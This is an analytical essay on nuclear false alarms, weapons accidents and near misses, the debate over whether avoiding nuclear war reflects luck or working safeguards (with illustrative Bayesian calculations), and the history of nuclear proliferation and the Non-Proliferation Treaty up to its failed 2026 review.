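NORAD released figures on its conferences for 1977 to 1984, which the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, reprinted in 1986:

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 |
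| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 |
| 1984 | 2,988 | 153 |
| Total | 20,784 | 1,152 |

Counting every routine conference gives some 20,000 false alarms, while counting only possible threats to North America gives about 1,150. Neither figure is a count of narrow escapes. Officers also held routine conferences when they moved or reconfigured a sensor, and Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained to President Carter in a memorandum, *False Missile Alerts* (1980), that duty officers dismissed most events quickly. A few lasted long enough for Strategic Air Command (SAC) to alert its crews.

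Threat assessment conferences are a better measure of serious alarms. Hart and Goldwater list four between January 1979 and June 1980, compared with 3,703 routine conferences and 147 on possible threats. The causes were a rocket body, test data, a Soviet training launch and a computer chip. Earlier threat assessment conferences included a seven-minute one in June 1978, caused by a computer error in a radar system. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the beginning, because that radar was among the last in the warning sequence and should not have been the first to detect anything.

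The figures also have a gap, because NORAD kept no record of false data from its own computers and communications until June 1980. All the routine conferences of 1979 and early 1980 followed a real detection or a change to the sensors, but NORAD staff thought false data occurred two or three times a year. The same kind of fault caused the two best-known American alarms. Anyone who builds a probability model on these counts has to choose between the two columns, and neither fits well.

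No comparable series exists for any other state. According to Lewis and colleagues, General Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, described frequent false alarms from unreliable equipment but gave no totals.

### Bombs that fell, burned or went missing

The Pentagon recognizes 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons, which it calls "Broken Arrows". According to Drollette's *Introduction: Near-misses, close calls, and early warnings*, the journalist Eric Schlosser argues that the true number is probably in the hundreds. Much of the difference arises because the Pentagon puts less severe mishaps in other categories.

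The accident that came closest to a nuclear explosion was probably the one near Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 24 January 1961. A B-52 bomber broke up in the air and released two hydrogen bombs of about 3.8 megatons each. Each bomb had several devices designed to let it arm only after the events of a real drop, such as the pulling of its arming pins and a timed fall. The break-up reproduced those events. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of its arming sequence and sent a firing signal on landing. A switch that the crew had left on "safe" blocked the signal. The other bomb hit the ground at high speed. Searchers found the same switch on that bomb showing "arm", but other steps in its arming sequence were incomplete.

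In a 1969 memorandum, Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. He worried that a stray electrical current during the bomber's break-up could have bypassed it. The switch blocked the signal as designed, but it was the only one of the bomb's several safety devices that was still effective, because the same accident had defeated all the others.

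On 17 January 1966, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling aircraft over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the bombs detonated when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium over farmland. The US Navy took about 80 days to recover another from the sea. On 21 January 1968, another B-52 caught fire and crashed on the ice near Thule, Greenland, and the conventional explosive in all four of its bombs detonated. Its crew had been monitoring the warning radar at Thule. Sagan pointed out that if the aircraft had hit the base, NORAD would have lost contact with it and the radar at the same time, much as it would in a Soviet attack.

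In September 1980 a technician working on a Titan II missile at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket, which fell down the silo and pierced a fuel tank. Hours later the missile exploded, killing one airman and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

More recent cases involve a loss of control over weapons. In August 2007 a B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its crew apparently believed were unarmed. No one noticed the mistake for about a day and a half. The missiles were unlikely to explode, but ground crews and flight crews had each skipped a check that would have revealed the warheads.

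On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead, and Pakistan did not retaliate. India acknowledged the launch two days later, blaming a technical malfunction, and in August dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. India treats the BrahMos as a conventional missile, but Pakistani officers watching it on radar could not confirm what it carried.

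### Locks and safer explosives

*Permissive action links* are locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that higher authorities hold. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. They mainly guard against theft and unauthorized use, and offer less protection in a crash.

*One-point safety* is meant to prevent a nuclear explosion in a fire or impact. In a fission weapon, conventional explosive must go off at several points almost simultaneously to squeeze the fissile material evenly. An accident usually sets it off at only one point. American designers must keep the chance that this produces a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT below one in a million. Six bombs stayed below that yield in the accidents at Palomares and Thule, but six cases, like the seven crises, are too few to show that the risk is small. Confidence in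 the standard therefore depends on laboratory tests and calculation.

From the late 1970s, designers also used *insensitive high explosives*, which are very hard to set off by fire or impact. These explosives might have prevented the plutonium contamination at Palomares and Thule. They are heavier for the same power, so the United States has kept older explosives in its main submarine warheads, where weight matters most. To address the electrical problem at Goldsboro, engineers added "strong links", which open only to a unique coded signal, and "weak links", which fail early in a fire and disable the weapon.

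The simplest change was to stop keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air. During much of the 1960s the United States had up to a dozen flying at all times. It reduced these flights after the accident at Palomares and ended them after the one at Thule.

### Fewer accidents, probably

Of the 32 accidents on the Pentagon's official list, 31 happened between 1950 and 1968 and one, at Damascus, Arkansas, between 1969 and 1980. At the earlier rate there would have been about 20 in those twelve years. The Pentagon compiled the whole list in 1981, so a change of definition is unlikely to explain the drop. Most of the earlier accidents involved aircraft, and armed bombers had since stopped flying round the clock. The risk should have fallen further after 1980, because the United States took its bombers off ground alert in 1991 and has scrapped most of its warheads.

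Other countries' records are less complete. A Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Atlantic in 1986 after an explosion in a missile tube. Lewis and colleagues note that a British and a French submarine, both nuclear-armed, collided in the Atlantic in February 2009.

It is harder to tell whether serious false alarms have become rarer. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures, which suggests that the new American procedures helped. No alarm since 1995 is known to have reached a head of state, but recent alarms may still be secret. The public learned of a brief false alert on 28 May 1980, a forerunner of the June alarms, only when the National Security Archive published documents in 2012. With a similar delay, an alarm from 2000 would become public in about 2032. Other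 nuclear-armed states are less open about false alarms than the United States.

China may be adding a new source of risk. The Pentagon has reported since 2020 that China is building satellites and radars so that part of its force can launch on warning. Chinese officers would face the same choice as American officers, but with far fewer years of false alarms to learn from.

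## Whether near misses show control or luck

People who agree on the facts of nuclear near misses draw opposite conclusions from them. Nobody fired a missile during the false alarm of June 1980, and the submarine B-59 did not fire a nuclear torpedo in 1962. Some people count dozens of occasions on which a nuclear war could have started and conclude that the world has been lucky, while others point out that none of them led to war and conclude that the safeguards work.

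### The argument from luck

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has taken the luck argument furthest. In "The Unbearable Lightness of Luck" (2017), he argued that scholars and officials overestimate how well governments can manage nuclear crises. He counts an outcome as luck when no participant controlled it, and he says anyone who calls such an outcome a success will be overconfident in the next crisis.

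The argument for luck is most persuasive when leaders did not know what danger they were in. Weiner, in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, notes that Kennedy and his advisers threatened the Soviet Union without knowing that nuclear weapons in Cuba were already operational. Kennedy at first favoured air strikes and then an invasion. According to the engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he had a week to reconsider because he pressed newspapers not to print the story. An alternative draft of his televised speech announced that the air force had already bombed the sites. Kennedy did not know about the tactical warheads, so they cannot be why he chose the blockade. But he did fear escalation in general, and that kind of caution also protects against dangers a leader has not thought of.

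Several insiders came to believe that luck played a part in avoiding nuclear disaster. Kalanyos (2025), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, lists the last commander of the Strategic Air Command, the KGB officer responsible for Cuba, and Dean Acheson. Robert McNamara also came to this view, after denying for years that luck had played a part in the Cuban crisis. Lewis and colleagues add that individuals sometimes prevented a disaster by disobeying protocol, which makes it harder to credit the protocol.

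### The argument from working safeguards

The opposing argument is that if each of the many alarms had stood a good chance of causing a war, at least one probably would have done so by now. Several independent barriers between a faulty sensor and a launch would explain why none did. Tertrais (2017), in *"On The Brink"—Really?*, argues that no incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear war.

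Popular accounts, and some scholarly ones, also make some incidents sound worse than they were. Weiner quotes Stanislav Petrov's remark about the Soviet false alarm of 1983, "They were lucky it was me on shift that night." She adds that another officer would probably have started a nuclear war by reporting the launches to his commander. That claim leaves out the levels of command above Petrov and the evidence that Soviet forces would have waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating.

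Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, criticizes a broader kind of alarm. From 1947 many people thought a third world war was almost inevitable. Later they expected dozens of new nuclear-armed states, and then some leading experts thought terrorists were nearly certain to set off a nuclear weapon in the United States. None of this has happened, and Gavin thinks such fears helped to justify aggressive American policies. He gives the luck argument more support than is suggested by people who sometimes cite him against it. His main targets are fears about proliferation and terrorism. He accepts that Cold War crises were often more dangerous than scholars had thought, and calls the superpowers' accidents and false alarms terrifying. Failed predictions of near-certain disaster are also no evidence against a risk of, say, one in ten.

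The two camps sometimes describe the same thing in different words. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, writes in Pearls and Irritations' *Eighty Years with the Bomb* (2025) that "only sheer dumb luck" has prevented another Hiroshima, and that the luck was having enough cool heads in the right places. Simon Beard, who studies human extinction, also observes that cool heads tend to prevail, but he treats this as a regular pattern that keeps the chance of escalation low. If armed forces select and train officers to stay calm, that calm should count as control rather than luck, just as a working radar does.

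### A test for luck

An outcome was lucky if it depended on a factor that no procedure or policy had secured. To test a near miss for luck, we can ask whether things would probably have gone differently without that factor, and whether any rule, design or training had made the factor likely to be present.

When a faulty chip caused false missile warnings on American screens in June 1980, officers checked the warnings against sensor data and compared their displays, as the system's designers had intended. Replacing any one of the officers would probably have changed little, so by this test the outcome was mostly due to control.

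On B-59, Vasili Arkhipov apparently calmed a captain who had called for his nuclear torpedo. The rule that other senior officers had to agree to a launch provided some restraint. But Arkhipov was aboard only because the brigade's chief of staff had to sail on one of the four submarines, and no policy put a man of his rank and temperament on each of them. Bennett writes that Arkhipov was reportedly the only one of the three top officers to object at first. The outcome was luck if the other two would have fired without him, but much less so if one of them would have changed his mind anyway. Bennett also asks whether Arkhipov usually won such arguments, which is unknown.

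So luck comes in degrees. Kalanyos would not accept this, because he defines luck as whatever risk management misses and holds that nobody can calculate it. He has a point, since no planner in 1962 could have calculated the probability of the events aboard B-59. But people who say the world has been lucky usually add that its luck will run out, which is a claim about probability. If luck had not even a rough probability, there would be no reason to expect it to run out.

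Kalanyos also suggests that leaders who feel they have been lucky may become more cautious. If so, a near miss would somewhat reduce the risk of another, but he examines only two episodes, both from 1983. Pelopidas's warning would still apply to leaders who attribute their escape to skill.

### What twenty incidents without a war are worth

Bayes' rule gives the general form of the inference. Call a system *fragile* if incidents fairly often turn into war and *robust* if they almost never do. After some new evidence, the odds that the system is fragile are:

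odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if fragile ÷ probability of the evidence if robust)

A near miss raises the estimated risk only if it is more likely in a fragile system than in a robust one. It may not be, because a robust system with sensitive sensors will also produce many alarms.

Here is an example with invented numbers. In the robust system, one incident in 1,000 leads to nuclear war. In the fragile system, one in 20 does. Someone who thinks the two equally likely then learns that there have been twenty incidents and no war. The chance of getting through all twenty is 0.999²⁰, or 98 per cent, in the robust system and 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, in the fragile one. The probability that the system is fragile falls from 50 per cent to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.98), about 27 per cent. (This sets aside the problem that some wars would leave nobody to do the sum.)

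The answer changes a great deal with the escalation rate assumed for the fragile system. All the numbers in this table are invented too, and the robust system stays at one in 1,000:

| Chance that an incident leads to war in the fragile system | Chance of no war in twenty incidents | Probability that the system is fragile, starting from 50% | Chance that the next incident leads to war |
|---|---|---|---|
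| 1% | 82% | 45% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 36% | 27% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.3% |

Twenty harmless incidents nearly rule out a very fragile system, which would almost certainly have failed by now. They are only weak evidence against a failure rate of one in 100 incidents, because a system with that rate would usually have survived all twenty. The middle row leaves the most risk, since a 5 per cent failure rate is high enough to matter and low enough that twenty incidents could pass without a failure.

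The calculation takes the twenty incidents as given, but their number is also evidence. Suppose incidents occur at random, and a fragile system would produce twenty on average over the period. If a robust system would produce fifteen, then seeing twenty roughly doubles the odds of fragility, and the 27 per cent in the middle row rises to 44 per cent. If a robust system would produce only ten, it rises to 95 per cent. Both camps are therefore partly right, since frequent incidents can be evidence of fragility and the fact that they all stopped is evidence of robustness. Nobody has worked out how many alarms a good system ought to have, so we can't tell which effect is larger.

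### When barriers fail together

The rate of one in 1,000 for the robust system could come from three barriers that each fail one time in ten, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. That multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. If instead something weakens all three at once in one incident in twenty, so that each fails half the time, the chance of war in such an incident is 12.5 per cent, and the average over all incidents rises to about 0.7 per cent, seven times the original figure. This system would still get through twenty incidents without a war 87 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent if the barriers were independent, so an observer could hardly tell the two systems apart from their records.

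A crisis is the most likely cause of several barriers weakening at once. Bennett notes that in a crisis, especially once forces are on alert, armed forces relax some safeguards, have less time to decide, and are more inclined to take a warning as real. An accident can also weaken several physical barriers at once, as the bomber's break-up at Goldsboro did. The best-documented false alarms mostly came when neither side expected an attack, so they are weak evidence about how officers would have handled the same warnings in October 1962.

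### Hellman's coin

Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955 and compares each year since then to a coin toss, with heads for a nuclear war and tails for none. He counts 66 tails in a row. That run alone is weak evidence of how often the coin lands heads. A coin that lands heads once in 100 tosses has a 52 per cent chance of giving 66 tails in a row, and one that lands heads once in 10,000 has a 99 per cent chance.

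But someone watching the coin can also see how it falls. A coin that drops flat on tails every time is probably weighted heavily towards tails, but if it sometimes teeters on its edge before it settles, heads is more likely than the results suggest. Hellman says the coin clearly teetered in 1962.

His example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank. The leaking fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Concorde's tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Engineers could therefore have measured how often the first two steps, tyre failure and tank rupture, occurred before any crash, and estimated the likelihood of the later steps from fires on other aircraft.

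The likelihood of the last steps to nuclear war is harder to estimate. Hellman suggests using failures of deterrence from before nuclear weapons existed, such as the one in 1914, as well as war games. The American general John Hyten described a game in 2018 that ended in global nuclear war. Such games may exaggerate the risk, because the players have nothing to lose and the organizers may want to practise escalation.

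Hellman thinks about 25 per cent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that B-59 would use its torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to. At Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an American superior's order because he feared it would lead to fighting with Russian troops. Hellman's first estimate is a 50 per cent chance that the British general would have agreed with the American, since one of the two men favoured the order. This method would produce a high figure for almost any near miss of this kind, because such incidents usually become famous when one person wanted to act and another refused, and those in which every officer dismissed the idea at once are rarely written about.

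Hellman is right that a near miss, which he compares to a teetering coin, is evidence, but an observer also needs to know how close it came to disaster. An alarm that the first duty officer dismisses is still far from disaster. The Goldsboro accident came much closer, because a single switch stopped the firing signal.

### How incidents get onto the list

All these calculations need a count of incidents, and the available lists are poor. Most known close calls are American, partly because, according to Bennett, the United States has declassified more documents than any other state. Much of what is known about Soviet incidents comes from American intelligence and from memoirs. At its peak the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads, with thousands on alert, so a short list of Soviet incidents is more likely to reflect secrecy than safety. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear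 weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) is one attempt to fill the gap. Even less is known about incidents in the other nuclear-armed states, some of which would have less warning of an attack. Participants usually have reasons to hide a close call, though a few have reasons to exaggerate one.

Stories also change as people retell them. The entries in the Future of Life Institute's popular timeline are quoted or paraphrased from other sources, so an incident that appears on several lists may come from a single account. One of the institute's members recalls a bear "triggering a nuclear alarm" in October 1962. In the usual account, the bear set off a sabotage alarm at one base, and faulty wiring at another turned this into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Beard describes Able Archer as a live-fire exercise, but it was a rehearsal of command procedures.

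Even careful lists contain mistakes. Bennett's includes a supposedly nuclear-armed American aircraft carrier near Taiwan in 1995. The United States had removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships by 1992, so the carrier was probably only nuclear-powered.

The number of near misses depends heavily on how they are defined. Bennett lists thirteen contexts in which accidental or unauthorized use was a danger, and deliberately errs on the side of including too many. He includes Britain's dispatch of ships carrying nuclear weapons to the Falklands in 1982, although nobody is known to have come near using them. He counts the Cuban crisis once, although he says it contained twelve incidents. Counting those separately would bring the list to at least 24, but they were hardly independent of one another.

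A longer list of near misses does not in itself mean more danger. Ten incidents with a 1 per cent chance of war each carry about the same total risk as a hundred with a 0.1 per cent chance each, roughly 10 per cent. Applying the escalation rate from the worst few cases to a long list of mild ones would overstate the risk.

It would help to record how many barriers were left when each incident stopped and whether a crisis was under way. Bennett notes that airlines and anaesthetists have made their work much safer by studying incidents as well as accidents. But they have many more cases and less reason to keep them secret. Able Archer has been studied more than most nuclear incidents, yet forty years later Fraise (2023), in *Able Archer*, concluded that historians still need more research to tell how close a call it was.

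## How far nuclear weapons have spread

Each new nuclear-armed state adds another command system that can fail and more rivalries in which a failure could start a war. Nine such states form 36 possible pairs, while 25 would form 300. Most of those pairs would have nothing to fight about, but incidents of every kind would probably be more common with 25 nuclear-armed states than with nine.

That was roughly the world President Kennedy feared. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the four nuclear powers of that year might become ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. By the end of 1975 there were six, or seven if one counts India, which had tested a device but had not yet built usable weapons. There are nine today:

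| State | First test, or first weapon if earlier | Position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | Recognized nuclear power |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | August 1949 | Recognized nuclear power |
| Britain | October 1952 | Recognized nuclear power |
| France | February 1960 | Recognized nuclear power |
| China | October 1964 | Recognized nuclear power |
| Israel | About 1967, with no confirmed test | Never joined |
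| India | Device tested May 1974, weapons by the late 1980s | Never joined |
| Pakistan | Late 1980s, tested May 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | October 2006 | Joined 1985, announced withdrawal 2003 |

Five states got the bomb in the first 19 years. Five more got it in the next 42, including South Africa, which later gave it up. No other state has got it in the 20 years since North Korea's first test.

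Kennedy gave his figures while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. He said these numbers might come about "unless we are successful", though people often quote them as a prediction that failed. The low total could mean that governments succeeded, or that fewer countries wanted the bomb than he supposed.

### Countries that stopped early

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) gives the fullest count of attempts. Since the late 1930s, 31 countries have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 have launched one, and ten have acquired weapons they could deliver. The ten are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa.

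Two-thirds of the countries that explored nuclear weapons never acquired them, but more than half of those that launched a programme did. Of the 21 that never acquired them, 14 stopped before launching a programme. Most of the restraint therefore came early, while governments were still deciding whether to commit. These counts are uncertain because programmes are secret and have no clear start date. Another published summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 programmes instead of 17.

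Many more states could build a bomb than have tried. *Nuclear latency* is the ability to make fissile material, and so to build a weapon fairly quickly, without having built one. In their 2015 dataset on latency, Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found about thirty countries that had at some point built a facility to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, though some of the facilities were only laboratories and some of the countries were nuclear-armed. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, uses a looser standard and refers to dozens of states with the money, science and technology to build a bomb. Japan is the clearest case, with more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that eight kilograms could make a bomb.

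### The treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is a bargain between two groups of states. The five that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons for now, but must pursue disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and opens its nuclear plants to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, it keeps the right to civil nuclear technology. A member may leave on three months' notice.

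The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. France, China and several states with active weapons programmes stayed out. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". Membership roughly doubled from 46 states in its first years to 91 in 1975. It is now 191, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

Inspectors originally checked whether a government's declarations were correct by measuring the material at the sites it had declared. They could not find sites it had left out. After the Gulf War of 1991, outsiders discovered that Iraq, a member under inspection, had a weapon design and about 36 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, more than enough for one bomb by the agency's measure. According to CSIS, experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test. The inspectors already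 knew about the uranium, which was largely reactor fuel from abroad, but they had missed the secret work on enrichment and on the weapon.

The agency then also began to check whether declarations were complete. From 1997 it asked members to accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. More than 130 have accepted it. Inspectors still largely missed a reactor that Syria was building in the desert until 2007. They did better with North Korea and Iran, and they confirmed that South Africa and Libya had given up their programmes.

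CSIS adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This is true but makes the treaty look slightly more effective than it was, because North Korea ran its plutonium plant while it was a member and built and tested bombs only after leaving.

### Does joining change what a state does?

Members of the treaty pursue nuclear weapons less often than non-members, but that alone is little evidence that the treaty works, because a government that never wanted the bomb has every reason to join. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons, and that each of the other 20 has a 10 per cent chance of pursuing them in a given year. All 80 uninterested states join the treaty, along with half of the others. The average chance of pursuit is then 1.1 per cent a year among the 90 members and 10 per cent among the ten outsiders, a ninefold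 gap, even though the treaty has not changed any government's behaviour.

Statistical studies disagree about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Of thirteen studies listed in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Because so few countries have acquired nuclear weapons, classifying one or two countries differently can change a study's result.

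Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) make the best attempt to deal with selection. They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its other characteristics. They then matched members with similar non-members, including on that estimated likelihood, and compared how the two groups behaved. They estimated the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

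If those rates held for all 186 members without recognized arsenals, about two would be pursuing the bomb in a typical year, compared with about twelve if the treaty had never existed. Twelve is surely too high, since most of the 186 have never shown any interest. But the treaty could plausibly have had a substantial effect on the smaller group of countries that were seriously tempted.

Matching can only balance what researchers can measure, and governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result, though a smaller one could still account for part of the sixfold gap. CSIS points out that a government may also join the treaty sincerely and be succeeded by one that regrets joining but would reveal its plans by expelling the inspectors. The treaty then restrains a state that had no wish for weapons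 when it signed.

### Suppliers

The first attempt to control supply began before the bomb existed. Officials of the wartime American project tried to secure the rights to every significant known deposit of uranium, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein. Uranium proved too common for this approach to last. After India's 1974 test, exporting countries concentrated on equipment. They agreed on a "trigger list" of items to sell only under inspection, and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports.

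These controls are in tension with the treaty's promise of civil technology. Fuhrmann's earlier study *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them, even when the help was as ordinary as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Selection is a problem here too, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for a reactor. But India, Israel and Pakistan all relied on foreign help, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole link.

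Controls can also work by slowing a project down. In "Botching the Bomb" (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans compared dedicated weapons projects from before and after 1970. All seven earlier projects succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later ones had succeeded, and they took about seventeen. If success had nothing to do with the date, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Hymans mostly blames bad management, arguing that dictators who bully their scientists get poor work from them. Libya, for instance, bought centrifuges on the black market and never got them working on any scale. Another reason for the gap is that the earlier group included the world's strongest industrial powers. Hymans's figures cannot separate these explanations.

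### Protectors and penalties

An ally protected by a nuclear-armed state has less need for its own bomb and could lose that protection by building one. In the 1960s the American government began deliberately using its protection to discourage allies from building bombs. After China's test in 1964, President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, what to do about the further spread of nuclear weapons. Many officials then thought it could not be stopped. According to Gavin, Secretary of State Dean Rusk suggested giving nuclear weapons to friendly countries such as India and Japan. The committee recommended making nonproliferation a far higher priority and using every means short of preventive attack, and Johnson backed the change.

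West Germany was the ally that most worried people, including its neighbours. Under its doctrine of "flexible response", the United States promised to have options other than an all-out nuclear strike if the Soviets attacked. Gavin argues that the doctrine was as much a way to reassure the West Germans and keep them from wanting a bomb as a plan for fighting Soviet forces. His evidence is that American leaders had little faith in its military logic and kept looking for ways to bring troops home. Moscow, meanwhile, suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions.

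In a 2004 comparison of countries, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way found that states without a great power's protection were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. But security guarantees don't always prevent proliferation. Britain and France both built bombs while allied to the United States.

Nicholas Miller's "The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions" (2014) argues that sanctions work mostly by deterring countries from starting weapons programs. Since the late 1970s, American law has provided for cutting off aid to countries that seek the means to make fissile material. Governments that depend on the United States can foresee the penalty and mostly don't start. Sanctions therefore fall mainly on governments that had decided they could bear them, such as Pakistan and North Korea, which built weapons anyway. Counting only those cases makes sanctions look less effective than they are.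 The argument is sound, but as with any claim about deterrence, the successes are hard to observe.

The treaty itself has no means of enforcement. States can punish violators with sanctions or bombing, but the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow notes that the decision is nearly always at the punishing state's discretion, so some violators are punished and others aren't.

### Countries that turned back

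Sweden began nuclear research in 1945 and by the late 1950s could probably have built a bomb within several years. The governing Social Democrats were divided, the armed forces worried that paying for a bomb would cut into their other budgets, and many Swedes assumed that the United States would intervene if the Soviet Union attacked. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. It decided against the bomb mainly for domestic reasons, although the expectation of American protection, which nobody had formally promised, made the choice easier.

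The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. President Park Chung-hee began South Korea's in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of its troops, and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. He cancelled the purchase in 1976, after the Americans threatened to withhold finance for reactors and to reconsider the alliance. Taiwan promised in the same years to stop but kept working. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at its nuclear institute who had been informing the CIA, defected with evidence, and American officials had the main research reactor shut down. Both countries had by then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had not stopped either from trying to build weapons but gave the United States a standard to hold them to.

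Argentina and Brazil are the best example of cooperation without a superpower. Under military rule, each built an enrichment plant outside international inspection and was suspicious of the other's, though it is unclear whether either had firmly decided to make a bomb. After civilian governments returned in the 1980s, the two presidents visited each other's plants, and in 1991 the countries set up a joint agency whose Brazilian inspectors check Argentine sites and vice versa. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

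South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the end of the programme in 1989, and technicians took apart the six finished bombs before the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat had faded, and white rule was ending. The government wanted to end its isolation, and some historians think it also did not want its successors to inherit the bombs.

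Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026) says Kazakhstan renounced the world's fourth-largest arsenal. The word "arsenal" overstates Kazakhstan's control, because Moscow kept the launch codes, and the three countries would have needed time and money to gain real control of the weapons. The United States and Russia jointly pressed for the warheads to go to Russia, and all of them were there by late 1996. In return, the three countries received aid and written assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect their borders. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, which has made it much harder to persuade other countries to accept such assurances.

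### Countries that got through

Export controls did not stop Israel from building nuclear weapons, because France secretly supplied the reactor at Dimona and the plant for extracting plutonium. The United States sent experts to visit Dimona during the 1960s, but Israeli staff hid the plutonium work from them. In 1969 President Nixon settled for an understanding that Israel would not announce or test its weapons, and the United States stopped pressing it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

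India also used foreign equipment. The plutonium for its 1974 test came from a reactor that Canada had provided and that ran on heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries that it would use what they supplied for peaceful purposes. India had no protector either. After China's test in 1964, Indian leaders asked the great powers about security guarantees but never got one they trusted. When India openly tested weapons in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions but lifted them within a few years, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its usual rules.

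Pakistan began its programme after losing a war to India in 1971. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a supplier to a European enrichment company, took centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands in 1975. His agents then bought parts from European firms, often legally, because the trigger list covered complete equipment better than components. China helped with the weapon design. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but restored it two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. By the time it cut the aid again, in 1990, Pakistan could build a bomb.

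Khan went on to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a private network, which also gave Libya a weapon design. The supplier countries had written their rules on the assumption that only governments could spread such technology. The network collapsed after October 2003, when Western agencies arranged the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

Inspection worked in North Korea, but enforcement failed. In 1992 chemists at the International Atomic Energy Agency analysed samples and found that the country had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. Other countries struggled to make North Korea comply because it could shell Seoul and China would not let it collapse. A 1994 deal froze its reactor but broke down in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested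 a bomb in 2006.

Several of these governments had a patron with priorities other than stopping their nuclear programmes. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Narang (2016) argues that how a state pursues the bomb affects its chance of success. One of the four strategies he describes is to shelter behind a great power that tolerates the programme. Pakistan did this with the United States in the 1980s, and North Korea has done it with China.

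### The treaty in 2026

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it about every five years and try to agree on a final document. They failed in 2015, when the United States blocked a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022, when Russia objected to language about the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied. On 22 May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row.

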